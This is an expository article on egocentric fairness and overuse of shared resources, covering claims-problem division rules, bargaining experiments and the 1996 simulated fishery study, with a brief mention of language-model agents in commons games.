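# Egocentric fairness and overuse of shared resources by unequal users, from fishery experiments to language-model agents

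## Shared resources, unequal users and rival rules for dividing a catch

Egocentric fairness is the tendency to judge a division fair when it favours oneself, whether or not one notices the bias. It becomes a practical problem when unequal parties share a resource such as a fishery, a pasture or an aquifer. A large fishing company and a family with one boat may each give an honest estimate of their fair share, yet the two shares together may exceed the number of fish the sea can replace. Wade-Benzoni, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (1996), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness in Asymmetric, Environmental Social Dilemmas*, linked the bias to overfishing in an experiment. Since 2024, researchers have also tested shared-resource games with language-model agents, which are large language models that receive a role and information about a situation and then choose actions in it. Overuse by either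 people or models has several possible causes, and it is hard to distinguish a biased sense of fairness from ordinary greed or distrust.

### The commons dilemma

In a commons dilemma, each user gains by taking more from a shared resource, but all lose if everyone does. Commons dilemmas are a type of social dilemma, which Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defined as a situation where the selfish choice gives each person a better outcome whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all choose selfishly. Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002), in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, add that the selfish choice harms the others more in total than it benefits the chooser. They reserve the term "commons dilemma" for cases where widespread selfishness threatens to exhaust a resource. *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas* (2004),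 by the same three psychologists, gives the example of a city that asks its residents to save water in a dry summer. Any household gets more water by ignoring the request, but if every household ignores it, the supply may run out.

The most famous version is Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it, while the whole group shares the loss from overgrazing. In Dawes's numerical example, ten herdsmen each graze one bull on a common, and each bull reaches 1,000 pounds. If one herdsman adds a second bull, all eleven reach only 900 pounds. He now has 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, but the other nine herdsmen lose 100 pounds each, and the herd's total weight falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

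Fish stocks replace themselves, so users can take some fish every year without harm. The sustainable total is the most that all users together can take in a period without shrinking the resource, and overharvesting means taking more than that. In the standard model of a fishery, which *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses to study language-model agents, a stock of size S grows each year by rS(1 − S/K). K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the habitat can support, and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed, fastest at half the carrying capacity, and slow again as the stock nears the carrying capacity. With K at 20,000 tons and r at 50%, a stock of 10,000 tons adds 2,500 tons a year.

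Users' ability to agree on how to divide such a total depends a good deal on how alike they are. They are alike in a symmetric dilemma, but in an asymmetric one they differ in capacity, past use, need, power or dependence on the resource. Nockur, Arndt and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Collective choice fosters sustainable resource management in the presence of asymmetric opportunities*. The 248 participants drew on a common resource in groups of four, and in the asymmetric groups some members could take more than others.

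De Kwaadsteniet (2007) points out in *Uncertainty in social dilemmas* that people with equal access to a resource often take equal shares, and that if everyone does so, the group uses the resource fully without overusing it. This obvious rule leaves less room for disagreement, but people can still be tempted to take more. In one of de Kwaadsteniet's experiments, some students learned that five people shared exactly 500 coins, while others learned only that the pool held between 100 and 900. In both cases, everyone would get nothing if the group took more than the pool held. Students who knew the pool's size took an average of 104 coins, close to the equal share of 100, but five harvests of that size would have exceeded the pool.

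### Three ways to divide 2,500 tons

Suppose four fleets can catch 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 tons a year, or 5,000 tons together. The sustainable total is 2,500, so the fleets must settle how much each gives up to halve the combined catch. Economists call this a claims problem because the claims on a fixed amount add up to more than that amount. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formulas for three classical solutions.

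Under the proportional rule, every user may take the same fraction of its capacity or past catch. Here that fraction is 2,500/5,000, so each fleet may catch half its capacity.

The equal-shares rule, which economists call "constrained equal awards", gives every user the same amount, up to its capacity. An even split of 2,500 tons among four fleets would give each 625, but the smallest fleet can catch only 500. It gets 500, and the other three divide the remaining 2,000 into shares of about 667. In symbols, a fleet with capacity c receives the smaller of c and λ, with λ set so that the awards sum to the total.

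The equal-cuts rule, or "constrained equal losses", makes every user give up the same amount, except that no user's share can fall below zero. Each fleet would give up 625 tons, but the smallest has only 500 to lose, so it stops fishing and the other three give up about 667 tons each. A fleet receives c − μ, or nothing if that is negative, with μ set in the same way as λ.

| Capacity (tons) | Proportional rule | Equal-shares rule | Equal-cuts rule | Best of the three for this fleet |
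|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 667 | 1,333 | 1,333 |
| 1,500 | 750 | 667 | 833 | 833 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 667 | 333 | 667 |
| 500 | 250 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Total: 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 3,333 |

The two larger fleets do best under equal cuts and the two smaller ones under equal shares. If each fleet adopts the rule that favours it, their claims add up to about 3,333 tons, or 133% of the sustainable total.

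Yet each user can appeal to an established principle. In *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2006) observe that all three rules equalize something, whether the ratio of award to claim (the proportional rule), the award itself, or the loss. Theorists have shown that only these three rules meet a certain set of reasonable requirements, one of which is that users with equal claims get equal awards. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trace the proportional rule to Aristotle and find equal treatment in the *Mishneh Torah*, a medieval code of Jewish law. The owner of the largest fleet can argue that everyone should make the same sacrifice, and the owner of the smallest can reply that nobody has a greater right to the fish than anybody else.

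Real quota systems often combine the principles by guaranteeing each producer a minimum and dividing the rest according to capacity or past production. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues turn that practice into a family of rules. With a guaranteed 250 tons each, the four fleets would get about 906, 719, 531 and 344 tons. Any other guarantee between zero and 667 tons gives another defensible division.

Each fleet's plan is also feasible on its own. *Fairness and efficiency in a subjective claims problem* (Gantner and Kerschbamer, 2016) describes partners who each have in mind a complete division that adds up exactly to the amount available. The part that a partner assigns to itself is its fair-share claim, the share it judges fair for itself. The four claims in the last column each come from a feasible plan, but they cannot all be met at once.

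Overshoot occurs with any capacities for which the rules give different divisions. Under any single rule the awards sum to the sustainable total, and a fleet that picks its favourite rule claims at least as much as that rule would give it. If the rules give different divisions, at least one fleet claims more, so the claims exceed the total. With four identical fleets, the claims match the total exactly because all the rules give the same division. Each fleet can catch 1,250 tons and gets 625 whether the rule halves capacities, equalises shares or equalises cuts, so no fleet gains by switching rules.

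Disinterested people do not find the three rules equally fair, which weakens the example. *Fairness in Bankruptcies* reports an experiment in which participants earned claims on firms by working, some firms failed, and third parties divided what remained. About 85% of these arbitrators endorsed the proportional rule. A smaller group followed equal cuts, and equal shares had almost no support. Gächter and Riedl likewise found that people answering as neutral arbitrators came closest to the proportional rule, though pairs who bargained for real money ended nearer to equal shares. A fleet that insists on equal shares may therefore be relying on a rule that few outsiders would choose.

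This weakens the argument less than it might seem. If either equal shares or equal cuts is ruled out, the self-favouring claims still come to about 2,917 tons, or 117% of the sustainable total. The claims fit within that total only if every fleet accepts the proportional rule. Also, the claims in both studies reflected performance, whereas a fleet's capacity may reflect inherited money or years of overfishing, so a neutral judge might well give capacity less weight.

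### Three routes to overuse

Suppose, then, that four fleets land 3,333 tons where 2,500 would be safe. The figure alone does not reveal why.

Users may be knowingly selfish, like Hardin's herdsman, who understands the arithmetic and adds the animal anyway because most of the harm falls on other people. A selfish fleet may agree that its fair share is 1,000 tons and still take more.

They may instead expect others to overuse the resource. Dawes concluded from the experiments of the time that people cooperate only if they have some reason to believe that others will too. Such beliefs should not affect a one-off choice by someone who cares only about payoff, since the selfish option earns more whatever others do. They matter to people who would hold back if others did but do not want to be the only ones. Fishers who distrust each other overharvest without believing their catches are fair, and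 might stop if they could be sure that others would too.

Users may also take too much because they sincerely believe it is their fair share. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) proposed that when a complex dispute leaves it unclear who is entitled to what, people lean towards the interpretation of "fair" that suits them. A blog essay, *Breaking the economist's monopoly on the Tragedy of the Commons*, applies this idea to shared resources, using the example of brownies at a communal meal. No guest knows how much the others like brownies. If each guest resolves that doubt in their own favour, they all decide that taking an extra one is fair and harmless, and the brownies run out as fast as they would among greedy guests. The essay offers only a hypothesis, since it rests on experience and introspection rather than data, as its author acknowledges.

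Users who mean to be fair can still deplete a shared resource, because each judges its catch by its own standard and finds it acceptable. If the fish stock described earlier starts at 10,000 tons and the fleets take their combined 3,333 tons after each year's growth, 9,167 tons remain after one year. A smaller stock grows more slowly, so the shortfall widens each year. About 6,400 tons remain after four years and 2,100 after seven. In the eighth year, the remaining fish and their growth total about 3,000 tons, so the fleets could not fill their claims even by catching every fish.

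Even if the fleets noticed the decline and recalculated, that would not solve the problem while each kept its favourite rule, and scarcity would make the mismatch worse. If the sustainable total fell to 1,000 tons, their claims would add up to 1,550 tons, or 155% of it.

All this assumes that people choose the rules that benefit them and then come to believe in those rules. *Self-interest and fairness* (Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido, 2012) provides direct evidence that people choose this way. Participants divided money produced by effort and tended to follow whichever principle of justice paid them most. The experiment cannot show whether they sincerely believed in those principles, because they kept what they awarded themselves, and a selfish person looking for an excuse would have acted the same way.

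Neuber (2021), in *Egocentric Norm Adoption*, removed that motive. Participants were arranged in pairs around a notional circle, and each pair divided points between the members of the next, so nobody could affect their own payoff. Some decisions required a choice between equality and efficiency, others between equality and reward for contribution. In each conflict, every participant had a role that one of the principles would favour. When deciding for strangers, participants still tended to choose the principle that would have benefited their own role. Their guesses about what others would choose were biased in the same direction, and Neuber infers from this that the process is largely unconscious. The study is good evidence that people can sincerely hold a standard that favours themselves, but it does not show that such standards deplete fisheries, because the participants shared no resource.

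*When Fairness Is Not Enough* comes closer to that question. It reports an experiment in which richer and poorer people had to raise a common sum or fail together. Success required them to give 50% of their wealth on average. Participants judged it fair for the rich to give 37.5% and the poor 40.4%, so a group that gave what its members thought fair would have failed. Part of the gap looks egocentric, since 31.5% of richer participants, against 15% of poorer ones, thought it fair for wealth to shift from poor to rich. But 42.4% of participants also named a total for the whole group that was too small. Disagreement over who should pay does not explain that, because people can set the total too low without favouring themselves over anyone else.

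Comparing equal with unequal users may help separate sincere over-claiming from greed and distrust, because only sincere over-claiming depends on conflicting fairness rules. But inequality may also increase distrust or let greedy users take more, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate over-claiming. Another approach is to follow the same people from unequal to equal opportunities, as the two studies in *From asymmetric to symmetric consumption opportunities* did with 640 participants in all, though habits from the unequal rounds may carry over into the equal ones.

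A better test is to ask each user before the harvest what share would be fair, what the others will take, and what they plan to take themselves. Selfish users can be expected to take more than they call fair, and distrustful users to do so mainly when they think the others will overharvest. Sincere over-claimers should take about what they call fair, but their claims should add up to more than the sustainable total. The answers can still mislead, because a greedy user has good reason to call a large catch fair. Claims about fairness are stronger evidence when the person making them has nothing to gain or does not yet know which fleet they will have.

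## Self-favouring fairness judgments before 1996

Research on self-favouring fairness began with shared work rather than shared resources. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked people how much they had contributed to joint efforts. When husbands and wives each estimated their own share of household tasks, the two estimates generally added up to more than 100%. Seminar members also gave themselves more credit for the discussion than the other members gave them.

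Ross and Sicoly thought people overestimated their share of joint work more because of memory than vanity. Someone who remembers every dinner they cooked may have missed much of what their partner did. People also took too much responsibility for bad things, such as marital arguments, which vanity does not easily explain.

According to equity theory, people think rewards should be proportional to contributions, so these estimates of work affect what they consider fair. If two partners each believe they did 60% of the work, they can honestly claim 120% of the pay between them. They agree on the rule but disagree about how much each of them did. The four fleets described earlier knew each other's capacities but disagreed about the rule.

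### Fair pay for ten hours and for seven

Messick and Sentis (1979), in *Fairness and Preference*, removed disagreement about the facts by telling participants exactly how long each person had worked. Thompson and Loewenstein, who report the figures given here, call this the first explicit study of egocentric bias in fairness judgments. Participants imagined that they and another person had done the same task, one for seven hours and the other for ten, and that the seven-hour worker had received $25. On average, they thought $35.24 was fair pay for the ten-hour worker when they were that worker, but $30.29 when the other person was.

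Equal hourly pay would give the ten-hour worker $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. Participants therefore granted nearly all of the extra $10.71 when they were the ten-hour worker, and about half of it when the other person was. The averages could mean that most people compromised, or that some chose equal total pay while others chose equal hourly pay. Faulty memory of who did what cannot explain the difference, because the hours were never in doubt.

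Messick and Sentis developed an explanation in a 1983 chapter. As Peters, van den Bos and Bobocel (2004) recount in *The moral superiority effect*, the two psychologists saw behaviour towards others as often involving a conflict between one's own wishes and other considerations, such as fairness. In their view, people first settle on the outcome they would like, then justify it by treating the features that support it as the important ones. Someone who worked seven hours, for example, comes to find the case for equal pay persuasive because equal pay benefits them.

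Nobody in the 1979 study earned anything, so being generous or greedy had no financial consequences for participants. An earlier experiment by Van Avermaet (1974) had used real money. Participants filled in a questionnaire for either 45 or 90 minutes, completing three or six sections, and learned how much another person had done. Each then received $7 and an envelope addressed to that person, with instructions to keep their own share and send the rest.

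Participants who had done twice as much on both measures kept $4.68, almost exactly the two-thirds that a proportional rule would give them. Those who had done half as much kept $3.33, which is between their proportional share of $2.33 and an equal split of $3.50. A pair with one participant from each group would have needed $8.01 to satisfy both, or 114% of the money. Participants who had worked longer but completed fewer sections kept $3.78, and those who had completed more sections in less time kept $4.18, which again comes to about 114%.

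Thompson and Loewenstein point out that Van Avermaet asked people to take their share but never told them to take a fair one. Some may have knowingly kept a little more than was fair. But greed does not easily explain why the people who had worked less sent away more than half of the money when they could have kept it all.

### How ambiguity produces incompatible claims

What is fair usually depends on several things. In a pay dispute, these might include hours, output, effort and the fact that both people took part, and no accepted formula fixes how much each should count. The proposed mechanism is that each party unknowingly gives more weight to whatever helps its own case. Each then sees its own claim as following from the facts and the other's as greedy.

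Suppose two people divide a sum. An equal share is E, and the larger contributor would get P under the proportional rule. The larger contributor claims E + w(P − E), where w is the weight they give to contribution, from 0 for an equal split to 1 for a fully proportional one. The other person, who gives contribution a weight of v, claims E − v(P − E). Together, the claims exceed the sum by (w − v)(P − E).

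As with the fleets, there is no excess if both sides use the same rule (w = v) or start out equal (P = E). In Van Avermaet's experiment, P − E was $1.17. The people who had done more behaved as though w were about 1, and those who had done less behaved as though v were about 0.15, which gives an excess of roughly a dollar.

Roth and Murnighan (1982) had shown that a second plausible rule can make bargaining more likely to fail. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning that player's own prize, $20 for one and $5 for the other. The two obvious solutions were an even split, which gave both players the same chance of winning, and a split of 20 tickets to the $20 player and 80 to the $5 player, which gave each an expected $4. The $20 player argued for the even split and the $5 player for 80 tickets, so together they claimed 30 more tickets than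 there were. Pairs failed to agree more often when the $5 player knew both prizes than when that player did not. But the players were bargaining for money, and each may have used the more profitable argument without believing it.

Thompson and Loewenstein considered three possible sources of the bias. People might take in the facts differently, remember different facts, or weigh the same facts differently. They cited a 1954 study by Hastorf and Cantril in support of the first. It showed students a film of a rough football game between Princeton and Dartmouth. Princeton students counted more than twice as many infractions by Dartmouth as by their own team, while Dartmouth students counted about the same number for each side.

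### Two simulated strikes

Thompson and Loewenstein then tested whether biased fairness judgments delay agreement. In their first experiment, 21 pairs of business students negotiated wages at a small steel firm, with one student in each pair representing the union and the other management. Both read the same five-page case. Each simulated day, they exchanged written wage offers without speaking, and they settled at the midpoint once the offers overlapped. After two days without a deal, a strike began, and its costs to both sides rose faster the longer it lasted.

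Before the bargaining, each student privately wrote down the wage they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. This answer did not affect their course grade, which depended on the value of their deal compared with those of others in the same role. Students therefore had little reason to misstate their view, though they already knew which side they were on.

On average, union negotiators put the fair wage at $10.61 an hour and management negotiators put it at $10.46. Under the rules of the exercise, that 15-cent difference was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. The average strike lasted 7.4 days, long enough to have cost the union about $640,000 and management about $1.56 million, so either side would have lost less by conceding the full 15 cents.

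Pairs who disagreed more about the fair wage also had longer strikes. Thompson and Loewenstein estimated the relationship as

strike days = 5.4 + 13.6 × (union's fair wage − management's fair wage, in dollars).

An extra ten cents of disagreement about the fair wage went with about 1.4 more days of strike, and this disagreement accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in strike length between pairs. Much of the delay had other causes, since the equation predicts a strike of more than five days even for a pair that agreed perfectly on what was fair. The correlation also does not prove that disagreement caused the remaining delay. The students stated their fair wages before bargaining, so the strikes cannot have shaped their answers, but a competitive student might both name a self-serving wage and hold out longer.

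In the second experiment, 180 participants bargained in pairs over teachers' salaries between $24,000 and $26,000, with one member representing the teachers' union and the other the board of education. Everyone knew both sides' gains and strike costs. Thompson and Loewenstein made the strike costs equal for some pairs and 50% higher for one side in others. They also gave some pairs background information about the dispute. Some of it helped the teachers (low pay for the state, larger classes, no more money for teaching assistants), and some helped the board (full dental coverage, free day care, tuition refunds). A separate group of 28 readers judged the information neutral on the whole.

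Half of the pairs stated a fair salary before bargaining, with the teachers' side naming about $25,250 and the board's side about $24,895, a gap of $355. The gap was only $170 among the other half, who answered after bargaining. Bargaining may have moderated people's views, or they may have persuaded themselves to accept the outcome. Larger disagreements again went with longer strikes among pairs asked beforehand, with a correlation of 0.50, but the correlation was close to zero among pairs asked afterwards.

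Teachers' negotiators who had read the background information thought a salary about $150 higher was fair than those who had not, while the board's negotiators did not reliably change their views. Only 22% of pairs with the information settled at the obvious midpoint of $25,000, compared with 43% of the other pairs.

Yet the information did not lengthen strikes, as it should have if it widens the fairness gap and a wider gap causes delay. The experiment may have been too small to detect this effect. Thompson and Loewenstein estimated that a $150 wider gap would be associated with about two-thirds of a day more on strike, while strike lengths typically varied by about five days. Their warning that more information can inflame a dispute is therefore better supported for opinions about fairness than for the length of strikes.

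The gap was $404 when the board faced the higher strike costs, $217 when costs were equal and $164 when the teachers faced the higher costs. Thompson and Loewenstein had predicted that the gap would be smallest when costs were equal. Inequality between the parties apparently does not always widen disagreement, and its effect may depend on which party it favours.

### What negotiators remembered

After the bargaining, Thompson and Loewenstein asked the participants who had read the background information, without warning, to list the facts that supported each side. They recalled an average of 4.18 facts in their own favour and 3.52 in the other side's, although everyone had read the same page. Among the board's negotiators, the salary they considered fair was about $37.50 lower for each additional fact by which their recall favoured their own side. The evidence of a link was weaker among the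 teachers' negotiators and was not statistically significant.

Participants also rated the importance of every fact they had listed. If people weigh facts in their own favour, they should have rated the facts that helped their side as more important, but neither side did. This is evidence against the weighting that Messick and Sentis's explanation depends on. Thompson and Loewenstein concluded that selective memory fitted their results best, though they did not rule weighting out. Negotiators may have dismissed inconvenient facts while reading and then forgotten them, which would have left them to rate only the facts they had not dismissed.

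The recall results are hard to interpret because the memory test came after as many as twenty days of simulated strike. Defending a position may have helped negotiators remember the facts that supported it, so one-sided memory could be a result of the conflict as well as a cause. Better evidence for weighting came much later from Neuber, whose participants favoured principles that suited their own role even when deciding for strangers. But that evidence is about how people weigh principles, whereas the negotiators were rating facts.

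### Unequal groups that followed a common rule

Some experiments of the same period found little sign of the bias in unequal groups. Many of them used a public good dilemma, in which members give up some of their own money or points to provide something that benefits everyone. If members start with different amounts, contributing equal amounts favours the richer ones, while contributing the same proportion favours the poorer ones. In 1993 Eric van Dijk, a psychologist at Leiden, expected self-interest to shape which of the two rules people chose, but he found no such bias.

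In *Incremental contribution in step-level public goods games with asymmetric players*, players with different endowments decided privately how much to give, and all received a fixed reward if the group reached a threshold. Players gave the same proportion of their endowments, but unequal groups still reached the threshold less often than equal ones. Rival fairness rules are therefore unlikely to be the only reason that inequality makes cooperation harder.

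Van Dijk and Wilke (1995), in *Coordination Rules in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, compared giving to a public good with taking from a shared resource, using groups of four. In the public good version, two members could give twice as much as the other two, and the group earned a bonus if it gave more than 120 points in total. In the resource version, two members could take twice as much as the other two, and the group earned the bonus if it left more than 120 points in a common pool.

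Givers tended to contribute in proportion to what they had. If two members have 80 points each, two have 40, and the group needs about 120, each richer member gives 40 points and each poorer one 20 under the proportional rule, whereas equal contributions would be 30 each. The richer members thus passed up equal contributions, a defensible rule that would have let them keep more. Takers chose amounts that kept differences in final outcomes small. Those who could take more would have gained from a proportional rule, but they also tended not to use the rule that favoured them. In an earlier experiment, *Asymmetry of Wealth and Public Good Provision* (1994), Van Dijk and Wilke had also found that members used contributions to a public good to redistribute unequal wealth.

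These findings concern what people did, which may differ from what they thought fair. A member who wants the bonus has to guess which rule the others will follow, and may adopt it for that reason alone. Economists call such an obvious choice a focal point. Stouten (2005), in *Virtue Summons the Fury*, traces the idea to David Hume, who imagined a Frenchman, a Spaniard and a German quarrelling over bottles of Burgundy, port and Rhenish wine. Of the 27 ways to hand out the bottles, the one that stands out gives each man the wine linked to his own country.

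Equal division is the most familiar rule of this kind. Allison and Messick (1990) studied it as a shortcut that people use when they share a resource, dividing the total by the number of people. Because people don't have to compare needs or contributions, they have little opportunity to weigh these in their own favour. Stouten reports that in unequal groups the proportional rule tends to prevail instead. When one rule stands out this clearly, people who prefer another may find it hard to believe that their preference is about fairness.

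That would explain Van Dijk's result, since his groups had little to argue about beyond who had how much. But a focal point does not always produce agreement. The teachers and the board had an obvious midpoint at $25,000, yet their ideas of a fair salary differed by $217 even when strike costs were equal. Fishing fleets have at least as much to argue about as those negotiators did, since they can appeal to capacity, past catches and dependence on the fishery. Wade-Benzoni and colleagues extended the idea to harvesting in 1996.

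## The 1996 fishery experiment and its measure of egocentric fairness

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues moved the study of self-favouring fairness from wages to a simulated fishery. Their article, in the journal Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes, examines what each user of a shared resource thinks is fair, what each expects the others to take, and what each decides to take. Earlier studies had mostly treated these questions separately, but all three answers are needed to tell sincere over-claiming from greed and distrust. The experiment also compared unequal users with equal ones and looked at what happened to their ideas of fairness when they talked to each other.

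### Four kinds of fishing

The participants were 180 business students in groups of four. In 31 groups, the members had unequal roles: one represented large commercial fishing, one small commercial fishing, one recreational fishing competitions and one recreational fishing tours. In the other 14 groups, all four members had equal roles. The sustainable total was apparently 2,500 tons, the same as for the four fleets described earlier.

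*Cooperation in Multicultural Negotiations* (Kopelman, Hardin and colleagues, 2016) describes in more detail what such participants know, using a later version of the exercise. Managers represented associations that were catching coastal sharks faster than the sharks could replace themselves. The associations shared the goal of reducing the catch, but each representative also had to maximize their own side's profit. An association's profit depended on its own harvest and the total harvest. The commercial side had a larger share of the current catch, and its profits depended less on the resource. Every representative knew every association's profit formula.

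The 1996 materials may have differed in detail, but full information of this kind suits a study of fairness because representatives with the same figures have much less room to disagree about the facts. They can still disagree about which facts should count.

Anyone rerunning the experiment needs profit formulas that create a dilemma. A simple invented version pays each association $10 for every ton it catches. For every ton of the total catch above 2,500, it charges all four associations: $2 for large commercial fishing, $3 for small commercial fishing, $4 for competitions and $5 for tours. Above that limit, catching another ton still earns the large commercial association $8 and the tours association $5, but the group loses $4 because the four together pay $14 in charges for $10 of income.

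The students had 30 minutes to discuss the problem. They could propose quotas and make promises, but no agreement was binding, and each then chose a harvest in private. A student could therefore support a compromise in the meeting and ignore it afterwards without being identified.

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues also used two recording conditions. The timing of participants' answers can matter, because those who write down a fair harvest before the discussion may feel bound to it later. A rerun can check for this by having some groups answer both before and after the discussion and others only after it.

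### Adding up the claims

Each student stated a fair harvest for all four group members, including themselves, so one group's answers form a four-by-four table. The figures below are invented and assume that the four associations currently catch 2,000, 1,200, 1,000 and 800 tons, and that everyone accepts a total harvest of 2,500 tons.

| Who is judging | Large commercial | Small commercial | Competitions | Tours | Total |
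|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial | **1,300** | 500 | 400 | 300 | 2,500 |
| Small commercial | 950 | **750** | 450 | 350 | 2,500 |
| Competitions | 950 | 550 | **650** | 350 | 2,500 |
| Tours | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | **400** | 2,500 |

The numbers in bold are the fair-share claims. Group egocentrism is the sum of these claims as fractions of the whole. Here the sum is 0.52 + 0.30 + 0.26 + 0.16 = 1.24, so the four members together claim 124% of what there is.

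A group that scores above 1 would not necessarily overfish, because the score measures disagreement about shares, not about how much anyone should catch. If all four members doubled every number in their rows, group egocentrism would still be 1.24, but their own claims would rise from 3,100 tons to 6,200. If they instead cut every number by a fifth, the score would again be 1.24, but their claims would come to 2,480 tons, just inside the sustainable total.

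The group score can also hide bias within a group. If one member claims too much and another claims too little, the two can cancel out and produce a score of 1 even when hardly anyone in the group agrees. This is a reason to score each member separately as well.

### Scoring one person's bias

Individual egocentrism is how much more a party judges fair for itself than the others judge fair for it. The obvious way to calculate it is to subtract the others' average judgment from the party's own claim. In the invented table, the tours representative claims 400 tons, while the other three representatives would allow it 300, 350 and 350, an average of about 333, so it looks biased by about 67 tons.

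But the tours representative has simply halved everyone's current catch. The gap arises because the others have increased their own shares, which leaves less for tours. An unbiased person in a biased group will therefore nearly always seem to be asking for too much.

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues corrected for the others' bias. The calculation here illustrates the principle, and their own formula may differ from it. Suppose that each member adds some amount to their own fair share and takes it equally from the other three. Call one member's bias *e*, and call the excess of all four claims over the total *X*, which is 600 tons here. The other three members' biases then add up to *X* − *e*. Each of them takes a third of their own bias from this member, so the average of their three judgments is too low by (*X* − *e*)/9. The raw gap, *g*, includes both parts:

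*g* = *e* + (*X* − *e*)/9, which gives *e* = (9*g* − *X*)/8.

| Association | Own claim | Others' average judgment | Raw gap | Corrected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial | 1,300 | 967 | 333 | 300 |
| Small commercial | 750 | 550 | 200 | 150 |
| Competitions | 650 | 450 | 200 | 150 |
| Tours | 400 | 333 | 67 | 0 |

The corrected figures add up to 600 tons, the amount by which the claims exceed the total, whereas the raw gaps add up to 800. As fractions of 2,500 tons, the corrected figures are 0.12, 0.06, 0.06 and 0, and their sum is group egocentrism minus 1. The correction is exact here only because the invented answers fit its assumption. Real people may take their extra tons mainly from the largest user, and equal deductions would then be the wrong adjustment.

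Corrections of this kind cannot establish who is right. If the tours association has a special claim to the fish and the other three all overlook it, its representative will score as egocentric even though their judgment is correct. Since the other three are also interested parties, a rerun could get a better standard by asking people with no role in the fishery to judge the same case, much as Thompson and Loewenstein asked separate readers whether their background information was neutral.

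### Unequal groups, equal groups and half an hour of talk

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues found egocentrism in both kinds of group, but more in the unequal ones. It fell after the discussion in both kinds. The table also shows the average member's claim implied by each score, which would be 25% if the four claims added up to 100%.

| Groups | Group egocentrism before discussion | After discussion | Average claim before | Average claim after |
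|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal roles | 1.23 | 1.11 | 30.75% | 27.75% |
| Equal roles | 1.14 | 1.03 | 28.5% | 25.75% |

Before the discussion, the average member of an unequal group showed a modest bias, claiming just under six percentage points more than a quarter. Together, four claims of that size exceeded the total by 23%, so people who each seem only slightly unreasonable can still be far from a workable division.

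The equal groups' score of 1.14 is surprising. The proportional, equal-shares and equal-cuts rules all give identical users a quarter each, but the average claim was 28.5%, so conflict between the rules cannot explain all the egocentrism in this experiment. If people have the bias seen in the equal groups whatever their position, inequality accounts for only 0.09 of the unequal groups' 0.23 excess over a score of 1, or about two-fifths.

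When asked for a fair harvest, some students may have given the one they hoped for. Others may have expected the rest of the group to overfish and thought it fair to protect themselves. In either case, the measure of egocentric fairness would also capture greed or distrust.

Discussion reduced the score by nearly the same amount in the unequal groups (0.12) as in the equal ones (0.11). In the equal groups, that removed most of the excess. Claiming more than a quarter of the fish is hard to defend to three people in exactly the same position, and an equal split is probably hard to reject once somebody has suggested it. The unequal groups kept an excess of 0.11, nearly half of what they had started with, and 0.08 of that was the difference between unequal and equal groups. Discussion seems to have removed the claims that nobody could justify, but many claims with some justification remained.

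That reading relies heavily on differences of a few hundredths, and only 14 groups had equal roles. The reduction in the unequal groups, by about half, is close to the difference Thompson and Loewenstein found between salary negotiators asked before and after bargaining. But the fishery groups could not make a binding agreement, so they had less of a settlement to rationalise than the negotiators did, although an informal understanding might have had a similar effect.

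Comparing answers before and after the meeting does not show how much of the change the meeting caused. Students also had more time to think, and people may give a more considered answer when asked the same question again. A rerun could have the students in some groups spend the 30 minutes alone with the case before answering again. If their scores fell just as far, hearing the other side would not explain the drop.

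### Ambiguity and the tours representatives

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues expected unequal roles to produce more egocentrism because they make it less clear what is fair. In the debriefing, students did defend different kinds of fairness arguments.

The spread of people's judgments measures ambiguity, however, not self-favouring bias. In the invented fishery, the four associations would get 1,000, 600, 500 and 400 tons under the proportional rule, and 625 tons each under equal shares. If the large commercial and tours representatives prefer the proportional rule and the other two prefer equal shares, their claims add up to 2,650 tons, a score of 1.06. If they swap preferences, the claims add up to 2,350 tons, a score of 0.94. The members disagree just as much in both cases, but the two scores average exactly 1 because the members' preferences are unrelated to their interests.

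If each representative chooses whichever of the two rules gives them the larger catch, the large commercial side picks the proportional rule and the other three pick equal shares. The claims then total 2,875 tons, and the score is 1.15. Ambiguity lets people choose among several defensible standards, and the bias is their tendency to choose the one that favours them. A wide spread of judgments in unequal groups would support the part of the theory about ambiguity, but only a score reliably above 1 would show that people's judgments favour themselves.

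The strength of the bias varied by role. Individual egocentrism was close to zero for the recreational tours representatives, who on average claimed about what the others would grant them after correction for the others' own bias. A general human tendency to favour oneself should have affected them too, so something about their position must have weakened or hidden it.

In the later version of the exercise, Kopelman and colleagues made recreational users' profits more sensitive to the state of the resource than commercial users' profits. This gives recreational users more reason to want a small total catch, but they can still want a large fraction of it. Because egocentrism is measured in fractions, greater dependence on the resource would not by itself explain low egocentrism. Recreational fishing as such is not an obvious explanation either, since the competitions role was also recreational.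 Perhaps the tours representatives had a weaker case for a large share, or the other students readily accepted their case. An average near zero could also conceal some representatives who claimed too much and others who claimed too little.

The tours representatives did not inflate their claims as the other students did, which suggests that not everyone took "fair" to mean "good for my side". Students in the other roles may still have been partly arguing their association's case. A rerun could test this by asking everyone for a fair division before assigning the roles, then asking again once they know which association they represent. The change between the two answers would measure each person's bias relative to their own earlier judgment, without relying on the opinions of three rivals.

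## Whether egocentric fairness caused the overharvesting in 1996

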